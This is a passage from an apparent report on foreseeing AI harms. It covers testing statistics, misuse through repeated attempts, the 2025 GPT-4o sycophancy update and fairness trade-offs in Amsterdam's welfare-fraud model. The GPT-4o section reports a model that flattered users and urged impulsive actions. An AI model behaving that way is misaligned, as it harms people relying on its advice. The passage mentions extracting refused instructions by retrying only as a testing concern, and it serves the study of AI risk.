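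Deliberate misuse is even harder to list in advance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating it as immature, particularly for the most advanced general-purpose systems. What these systems can do depends on the prompts and tools people give them. The paper adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways someone could misuse their system.

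People who misuse a chatbot also learn from failed attempts, and they can keep trying after the red team has finished its few days of testing. A landlord who wants the charity's chatbot to help him frighten a tenant can try 40 wordings, then post the one that works on a forum for other landlords. If the charity blocks that wording, he can look for another.

Sometimes a misuser doesn't need to reword a question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a question a model usually refuses can still produce useful instructions if someone asks it often enough. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a person who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who asked the same question ten times would most likely see only refusals.

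### Safe changes that combine badly

The charity plans two improvements to its chatbot. One shortens the answers, because tenants stop reading after a few sentences. The other lets the chatbot remember what tenants have told it, so tenants don't have to repeat themselves. Staff test the two changes separately, and each reduces mistakes.

A tenant moves into a house where the landlord lives downstairs, and receives an eviction notice. She has seven days to contest it, but the chatbot still has her old address stored, where the landlord lived elsewhere, and tells her she has 14. The chatbot's longer answers used to include "if your landlord doesn't live in the building", which would have alerted her to the mistake. The short answer leaves this out, and she misses the deadline.

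The charity could have tested the combined version, as a careful developer would. But staff probably wrote the test questions by considering what each change might break on its own, so they would have checked whether short answers were still correct and whether the chatbot remembered facts accurately. To catch this failure, they also needed a test tenant who moved house between conversations.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

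A system that passes all 3,000 of a developer's tests may still fail as often as about once in 1,000 uses. This is the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate, assuming the tests are independent and representative of real use.

Suppose the system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and the developer runs *n* independent tests that resemble real use. The chance that one test is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer wants to know how high *p* could be before a completely clean run would become surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

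(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system has no failures in *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the true rate were any higher, the developer would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate could also be much lower, or zero.

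After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. The number of failures this allows depends on how often people use the system. The table compares a chatbot like the charity's, assuming it answers 8,000 questions a year, with a service that people use ten million times a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a year in 8,000 uses | Failures a day in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
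| 300 | 1 in 100 | up to 80 | up to 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | up to 8 | up to 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | fewer than 1 | up to 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | fewer than 1 | up to 1 |

The charity might accept eight wrong answers a year if they concerned boiler repairs. But the same 3,000 clean tests can't rule out ten thousand failures a day, which would be a serious problem for most services. The developer would need 30 million clean tests to lower the limit to one failure a day. According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day.

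The chance of at least one dangerous answer is 1 minus the product of every query's chance of a safe answer, which can differ from query to query. If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, three thousand tests have about a 0.3% chance of revealing the problem. Ten million uses would produce about ten dangerous answers on average, and almost certainly at least one.

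Jones and colleagues also propose a way to learn more from each test. They measure how likely each query is to produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did, and then look at the riskiest queries in the test set. The risk of the worst query tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so they can extend the trend to a much larger number of queries.

The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is a useful early warning, but a forecast risk of 1% could still mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the worst risk about a third of the time. The forecasts work for up to about a thousand times as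 many queries as the test set contains, so 3,000 tests would cover three million uses, or about seven hours of traffic for a service with ten million uses a day.

### When the calculation fails

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, and they often aren't. Suppose the charity's chatbot passes 3,000 tests based on daytime phone calls, but 2% of its users write late at night after drinking, and it misunderstands half of them. The failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the calculated bound of 0.1%, and more tests of daytime questions would lower the bound without making it more accurate. Amsterdam had a similar problem with a model for checking welfare applications, because the applicants differed from the people in its training data. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial with real users can partly solve the problem, but not when use changes over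 time.

The tests must also be independent. A developer might write 100 questions and use software to reword each one 30 times, producing 3,000 tests. If the system responds to every version of a question in the same way, those tests provide no more information than the original 100 questions. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, which would allow 300,000 failures a day at ten million daily uses.

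A person or program also has to recognise each failure. If a grader notices only half of the failures, 3,000 tests with no reported failures are compatible with a failure rate as high as 2 in 1,000, double the usual bound. For some subjects, it is hard to decide what counts as a failure. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge its models' replies on mental health, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

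A bound on the overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group, as the charity found with tenants whose landlord lives in the building. The bound doesn't apply to misusers, because they choose questions to cause a failure. Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests also goes back to zero if the supplier replaces the model.

### People in crisis among ChatGPT's users

In a service as large as ChatGPT, even a small percentage of users is many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

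By September 2026, OpenAI said more than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week. If the 2025 percentages still held, at least 700,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and at least 1.5 million would show indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The percentages may have changed, so these figures only illustrate the scale.

The figures also count people in difficulty, not failures by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have received a helpful reply. But the figures do show how often ChatGPT is used in situations where a bad reply could be very serious. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would include, on average, fewer than one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

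For this reason, OpenAI also tests its models on difficult cases. On more than 1,000 challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader judged 91% of the replies of a new version of GPT-5 to be acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.5 million would not give a valid estimate of the number of bad replies a week. A random sample would give a realistic failure rate but contain hardly any of the cases that matter most.

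The percentages are uncertain because the conditions are so rare. If seven of 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detection system that finds all seven and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others would report about 17 people, 10 of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that small differences in method can change its figures considerably.

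### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how this had happened.

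The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

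OpenAI did test the combined model. The table shows its main checks.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared datasets, including maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across when experienced staff talked to it | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy |
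| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | How a small number of real users responded to the new version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. It was also researching emotional reliance. But it had not yet turned any of this into a test that a model had to pass before release. Some expert testers were uneasy about the update, mainly because of the change in tone and style, but they had only their impressions, while the model's scores were good and users were satisfied. OpenAI launched the update and later described this as the wrong call.

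Staff spent the next two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A bigger A/B test would probably not have prevented the launch. The trial measured whether users liked the new version, and they did, so testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result. OpenAI said in its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone might give a thumbs-up to a message encouraging him to quit his job, then regret quitting two months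 later when his savings run out.

The way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI said that many people now asked it for deeply personal advice, a use that the company had seen less of even a year earlier and hadn't treated as a primary focus. Flattery matters more when someone is deciding whether to leave her husband than when she wants help with a spreadsheet.

People inside OpenAI had foreseen this harm and could have tested for it. It happened partly because the tests had a gap and partly because the company put good numbers ahead of testers' doubts, a choice that isn't unique to OpenAI. This account comes from OpenAI itself, which doesn't say how many testers had doubts or how strongly they expressed them, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

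OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and planned to let users opt into early testing in some cases. The new tests should catch another update with the same fault. Opt-in testing may find faults that nobody has thought of, although people who volunteer to test software probably differ from those who turn to ChatGPT when they are most distressed.

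The episode fits Collingridge's advice in one respect: the old model was still available, so OpenAI could correct its mistake in about a day, much faster than anyone could replace a badly designed power station. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and restoring the old model couldn't undo whatever some of them had already done on the new one's advice.

### What incidents involving children add

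The Character.AI case is one of 1,331 publicly reported incidents that Jiao and colleagues collected, all involving at least one person under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from a repository called AIAAIC, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. For each incident, the researchers recorded the harm and the one failure most directly linked to it, then sorted the failures into four groups.

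| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share | Largest category within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and governance | 779 | 59% | Use that broke the norms of its setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

One example of the largest category is from 2023, when Snap put a chatbot into an app popular with minors and it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Governance failures accounted for 227 incidents. In one, US regulators took action against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings after their parents had asked it to delete them. Testing a speech model would not show what the company does with the recordings.

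In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, pupils used an app to create fake nude images of their female classmates and shared them. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards designed to protect its users would not have protected them. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Researchers classified the incident as a model failure but attributed its severity to the school's procedure, which did not require anyone to confirm the alarm before an armed response. A laboratory test could have estimated how often the detector raises false alarms, but not how the police would respond to one.

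Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but can't by itself anticipate the harms most often reported for children. Their counts support this only tentatively. Two researchers independently classified a sample of 150 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for types of failure. By convention, firm conclusions need more than 0.80, and tentative ones need at least 0.67. The researchers also judged whether to flag cases as plausible worst cases because reports couldn't confirm how far the harm had gone. Their agreement on this was 0.58 on a similar measure, Cohen's kappa.

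The researchers found it hardest to separate broken norms from governance failures, and improper use from malicious use. Each of these confusions occurs within one of the four groups, so the group totals may be more reliable than the numbers for individual categories. Recording only the most direct failure probably affects the totals more than these confusions do. In Almendralejo, the most direct failure was malicious use by pupils, but somebody had also built and released a tool that would make a nude image from a photograph of a child. A researcher who looked for the earliest failure instead of the most direct one might blame developers more often.

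The incidents come mainly from English-language news and legal reports, and one company's product can account for many entries. Like other incident data, they overrepresent sudden events relative to slow harms, so the 146 incidents involving overreliance or misleadingly human-like design probably understate that problem. Tests of single replies are likely to miss these slow harms too.

The researchers did not record whether the systems involved had passed any safety tests, so the study can't show how often a system that is "safe by benchmark" later harms a child. The small share of model failures could also mean that testing works, because if tests catch most of a model's faults before release, the remaining incidents will mostly have other causes. To distinguish this from a failure of testing, researchers would need to know which faults developers had found and fixed before launch, and companies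 rarely publish that.

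## Can every harm be reduced at once?

A developer can foresee several harms, test for each and still be unable to reduce them all, because a change that lessens one may worsen another. Amsterdam ran into this problem with Smart Check, a model the city built with unusual care to screen welfare applications. The city tested the model for bias and corrected what it found, but bias in the opposite direction appeared when the model scored live applications.

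### What Amsterdam wanted

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

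Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias. It also hoped to protect applicants, who must repay any overpayment. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. One city document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

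The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. A score above 0.56 flagged the application for investigation. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a flag did not decide the outcome by itself, because one employee checked it, another investigated and a third decided on the benefit.

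Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. City employees had labelled each case as worth investigating or not, and the city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants as suspicious, the model would learn to make the same mistake. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* also points out that more than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

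The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, did not. The council persuaded the developers to drop some features, including age, but in March 2022 it advised the city to stop the project. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

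### How the bias changed direction

The city first ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

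To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among cases with nothing to investigate, they did the opposite. This weakened the link the model could learn between nationality and suspicion.

After the correction, wrong flags were almost equally common among Western and non-Western nationals, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the city hadn't compared full-time parents with other applicants. The parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the gap.

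The city then piloted the model, Smart Check, on live applications, scoring nearly 1,600 of them. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but started in April according to the city's own pages. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, reversing both original biases. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations mostly increased, and that the model was barely better than caseworkers at choosing applications that deserved investigation.

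The increase probably occurred because the threshold score of 0.56 was too low, since suspicious cases were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 82 of the women and 67 of the men. Women would then have been wrongly flagged 22% more often, but a model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

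The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account of the pilot. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts differ on performance, but the bias findings in either one were a problem for the city, because it had made preventing unintended discrimination a condition of continuing. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted perhaps 12 more months to refine it.

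Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city council agreed with him in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Lighthouse Reports' figures have their own limits. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. The journalists saw no sign of tampering but had to trust the results. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the direction of the results was the same.

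### Measures of fairness

Whether the first model was biased, and against whom, depends on what one counts. A *false positive* here is an applicant the model flags although there is nothing to find. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the model before reweighting.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | Everyone flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
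| False discovery rate | False positives, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | False positives, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | False positives, as a share of applicants with nothing to find | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Based on these figures, the model would flag 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and there would be nothing to find for 530 of the 1,000. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag 530, 177 of them wrongly, and there would be nothing to find for 403.

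Flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken (137 of 346, or 40%) than flags against non-Dutch applicants (177 of 530, or 33%), so a Dutch applicant could reasonably complain. A non-Dutch applicant with a correct application could also complain, because she had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position. Both complaints would be accurate, and they concern the same decisions by the same model.

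Equal flagging rates are known as *statistical parity*. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a rough version of this standard in American employment law, the four-fifths rule. Under the rule, a protected group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's. Smart Check wasn't a hiring tool, but its first model would have failed this test if not being flagged counts as the favourable outcome. The model left 47% of non-Dutch applicants and 65% of Dutch applicants unflagged, a ratio of 72%.

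Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across groups. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share differs from the false positive rate, which covers only applicants who should not have been flagged. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged when measured by the share, and 70% more likely when measured by the rate.

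### Why the error measures cannot all be equal

Algebra shows why the city couldn't equalise every measure across groups at once. Let *p* be a group's *base rate*, the proportion of its applicants with something to find. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the proportion of those applicants whom the model flags. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the proportion of flags that are correct, or 1 minus the false discovery rate. FPR is the false positive rate.

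In a group of *N* applicants, *pN* have something to find, and the model flags TPR × *pN* of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* applicants with nothing to find gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Suppose that, in each of two groups, a model catches half of the people with something to find, and 60% of its flags are correct. The groups' base rates are 47% and 60%, roughly those implied by the Dutch and non-Dutch figures.

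| Per 1,000 applicants | Base rate 47% | Base rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Something to find | 470 | 600 |
| Correct flags | 235 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 157 | 200 |
| Nothing to find | 530 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 50% |

The false positive rates differ because *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.89 for one group and 1.5 for the other, while everything else on the right of the equation is the same. If the developer makes the false positive rates equal, the PPV or the TPR has to differ instead. Leaving aside models that catch nobody, all three can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags anybody wrongly. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives Amsterdam's preferred measure, the false positive share, which also depends on *p*, so the same conflict arises.

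*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, and with that difference, equally reliable ratings had to come with unequal error rates. A developer can choose which equality to give up, but some choices produce many errors. To equalise the false positive rates while keeping the ratings equally reliable, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

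Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They wanted scores to be *calibrated*, meaning that among people in either group with a score of 0.3, 30% really have something to find. They also wanted people with something to find to have the same average score in both groups, here called *y*, and people with nothing to find to have the same average, *x*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. Rearranged, this is

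*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

If the two groups have different base rates, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy this condition for both only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means prediction is perfect. The result holds whether a program or a caseworker assigns the scores.

Requiring equal flagging rates as well creates another conflict. A model with the same true and false positive rates in both groups will flag a larger share of the group with the higher base rate, unless it flags people with and without problems equally often. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that requiring both kinds of equality leaves only random selection. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits earlier work with showing that any two of equal flagging rates, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ.

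All of this takes the recorded base rates as given, and they may be wrong. Chouldechova warns that her data show only people who were caught reoffending. Amsterdam's labels came from its caseworkers, and base rates of 47% and 60% are too far above the 7% they normally flagged to be read as the true proportion of faulty applications in the city. Changing the data to make the rates equal may not help either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data this way and appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

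### What the result leaves open

Under the equation, reducing bias by one definition doesn't have to increase it by another, although Lighthouse Reports says it always will. It did in Amsterdam, where the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially after reweighting. But suppose the city finds new information, such as a pension record, that clears 75 of the 137 wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and 90 of the 177 non-Dutch ones, while the correct flags stay the same.

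| | Before: Dutch | Before: non-Dutch | After: Dutch | After: non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | 35% | 53% | 27% | 44% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 33% | 23% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% | 12% | 22% |

Both groups are better off, and the gap between them narrows on every measure, though none of the gaps closes completely. The theorem rules out only exact equality between groups. It doesn't imply that every improvement for one group must hurt another.

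Exact equality may also be unnecessary. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked how often false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV could all be within a few percentage points between groups. With a tolerance of five points, they found many workable combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points. Amsterdam's base rates differed by about 13 points. For instance, a model could catch 60% of Dutch applicants with something to find and 55% of non-Dutch ones, and be right in 70% of its flags against Dutch applicants and 75% of those against non-Dutch applicants. The false positive rates would then be about 23% for Dutch applicants and 28% for non-Dutch applicants.

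Somebody would still have to build that model, and only 60% and 67% of the first Smart Check's flags were correct. Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for selections of people that would meet all three conditions, and often found some. They already knew the outcomes, so they showed that a fair selection existed, but not that a developer could have picked it in advance. When predicting results in a German exam in Ukraine, they found no such selection of any size between rural and urban pupils, whose base rates were 27% and 9%. Combining characteristics such as race and sex tends to widen the differences in base rates and leave fewer such selections.

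### Better data, lighter consequences or no model

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) argue that developers should look for the cause of a gap in accuracy between groups before they constrain a model to hide it. If a model does badly on a group because the training data include too few of its members, more records will help. If the model is too simple to fit both groups, the developer can use a more flexible one. Sometimes the available information predicts less well for one group, perhaps because its members' income comes from abroad and the city has no record of it. A new variable might fix that, but more of the same records won't.

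In tests on predicting income, hospital deaths and book ratings, Chen and colleagues found that collecting more data often reduced discrimination without loss of accuracy. But they set aside historical bias in the labels, one of the main worries in Amsterdam. If a city collects more labels with the same bias, its model will only reproduce that bias more precisely.

A perfectly accurate model wouldn't satisfy everyone either. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, notes that perfect predictions of reoffending would still lead to more Black defendants being jailed before trial, because poverty and discrimination have raised their measured risk. He thinks the conflict looks inescapable mainly because people consider only the moment of decision. Reformers can also address the causes of the difference between groups, or change what happens to people with high scores. If non-Dutch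 applicants in Amsterdam make more mistakes because the form is hard to follow in a second language, translating it would bring the base rates closer together and prevent some investigations.

Lighter consequences reduce the harm each error does, even if the error rates remain unequal. A wrongly flagged applicant might get a phone call about a missing document instead of a home visit. Green reports that several American jurisdictions saw no rise in reoffending after they stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, suggested looking instead for people entitled to welfare who haven't applied. A false positive would then mean an unnecessary offer of help.

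*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows that changing the consequences of being flagged can even remove the mathematical conflict. In its model, the penalty or reward for being flagged influences whether people comply. An institution first equalises the error rates, then adjusts the penalty or reward for each group until both comply equally often. With the error rates and base rates equal, the other terms in the equation are equal too. However, the same decision may then carry a bigger fine for one group than for the other. The method also works only if people respond to incentives, and a higher penalty wouldn't help an applicant who misunderstood a question about savings.

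The Participation Council and de Zwart preferred not to use a model at all. Not using one removes a model's particular faults and the risk that officials will hide behind its scores, but the conflict remains, because caseworkers also have to choose whom to investigate, and Amsterdam's had their own biases. Until 2007, the department avoided that choice by visiting every applicant at home, which made the false positive rate 100% for every group.

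### Privacy against bias testing

Smart Check didn't use nationality or gender, but the city needed both to discover that the model was biased. Leaving sensitive information out of a model protects people less than it seems to, because other features can be correlated with it, and deleting the information would make the resulting bias much harder to find. But an office could leak or misuse any records of people's backgrounds that it keeps for testing. The Participation Council had already objected that the city was processing too much personal data to detect a small number of irregularities.

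This conflict affects outside auditors most. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how its journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned totals, an arrangement they believe was the first of its kind. It protected applicants' records and still uncovered the bias against parents. But the totals covered only one characteristic at a time, such as gender, citizenship or parenthood. De Zwart had warned that a model could look fair to migrants and to women while treating migrant women unfairly, and these totals can't show whether this happened. Totals for combinations of characteristics could, but some groups would then be so small that a figure might identify a person.

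Auditors can also search for groups that a system treats differently, without first sorting people by ethnicity or sex. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used an unsupervised bias detection tool of this kind on a Dutch government system. Such a tool can point to a suspicious cluster of people, but auditors still need background information, at least in aggregate, to find out whether the cluster consists mostly of migrants or of people who happen to share a type of housing.

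### Caution against usefulness

Amsterdam could have raised Smart Check's threshold so that it flagged fewer applicants. For every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the first model correctly flagged 209 and wrongly flagged 137. Suppose a higher threshold reduced these numbers to 150 and 68. It would spare 69 people a needless investigation, but it would also miss another 59 faulty applications. Some of those applicants would receive too much money and later have to repay it, which is the harm the city built the model to prevent. Which threshold is better depends on how bad a home visit is compared with a debt, and on who bears each.

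Cancelling the model was more cautious still, but it also had a downside of uncertain size. The city gave up the projected benefit of sparing 125 people from debt collection, but that projection dates from before the pilot, and Lighthouse Reports' findings give little reason to believe it. Another year of testing might have produced a better model, but it would also have exposed more applicants to possible discrimination.

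Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that stopping the pilot was "a bit like no decision", because it returned applicants to a process with its own biases. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a city chooses to introduce a new system, so it can reasonably require proof first. That justifies stopping the pilot, but not failing to address the caseworkers' bias. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

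## Why are foreseen harms not always prevented?

Amsterdam looked for bias in its model, found some and cancelled the project. Organisations that do not check for harms often say afterwards that nobody can anticipate everything. This is sometimes a fair defence, but organisations also use it when they could easily have found the harm or had been warned about it before launch.

### When ignorance is an excuse

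Kristian Hammond, who directs Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI), rejects the defence that nobody is to blame for missing a harm because nobody can find them all. In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, he argues that this would give companies no reason to look. He suggests some simple methods. A team can read about past incidents with similar products, or ask people who work in the field to imagine good and bad outcomes. It can also change an assumption about its business and consider how the harms would change. If Facebook charged a subscription, for instance, it would no longer need to keep people on the site all day, so users would be less prone to addiction. Hammond doesn't expect these methods to find every harm, but a company that had tried them could at least say what it had done.

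Philosophers call ignorance *culpable* if the person is to blame for it. In an example from Holly Smith's 1983 paper *Culpable Ignorance*, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He didn't know about the danger because he hadn't read the latest issue of his medical journal, which described it. Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that such blame is hard to establish. The doctor is to blame for the injury only if he is to blame for not reading the journal, and he may have sincerely thought it could wait. For Rosen, the blame has to go back to a moment when the doctor knew he was doing wrong, and outsiders can seldom be sure there was one.

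Rosen's argument concerns a person's state of mind, but a claimant who can't pay her rent usually asks whether the benefits office took the care it owed her. Courts often decide such questions without proof that anyone knowingly did wrong. By that standard of care, ignorance is a poor excuse if similar systems had already caused the harm, if the office could easily have found out, or if someone had warned it.

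Suppose an analyst could have run the claims tool on 2,000 old claims in two days. That would have revealed the bias against people with irregular earnings, which costs 60 of them six weeks' money every year. Now suppose that after the launch a bank starts closing the accounts of customers whose benefits stop, and tells nobody. The office could have foreseen this only by asking every bank about plans the banks hadn't made yet. The office's ignorance seems excusable, at least until the first customer complains.

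### Early warnings about sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of a real person naked or in a sexual act, are a clear case of a foreseen harm. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. That summer, a small team released DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images from photographs of women, and withdrew it within days because they thought people were too likely to misuse it.

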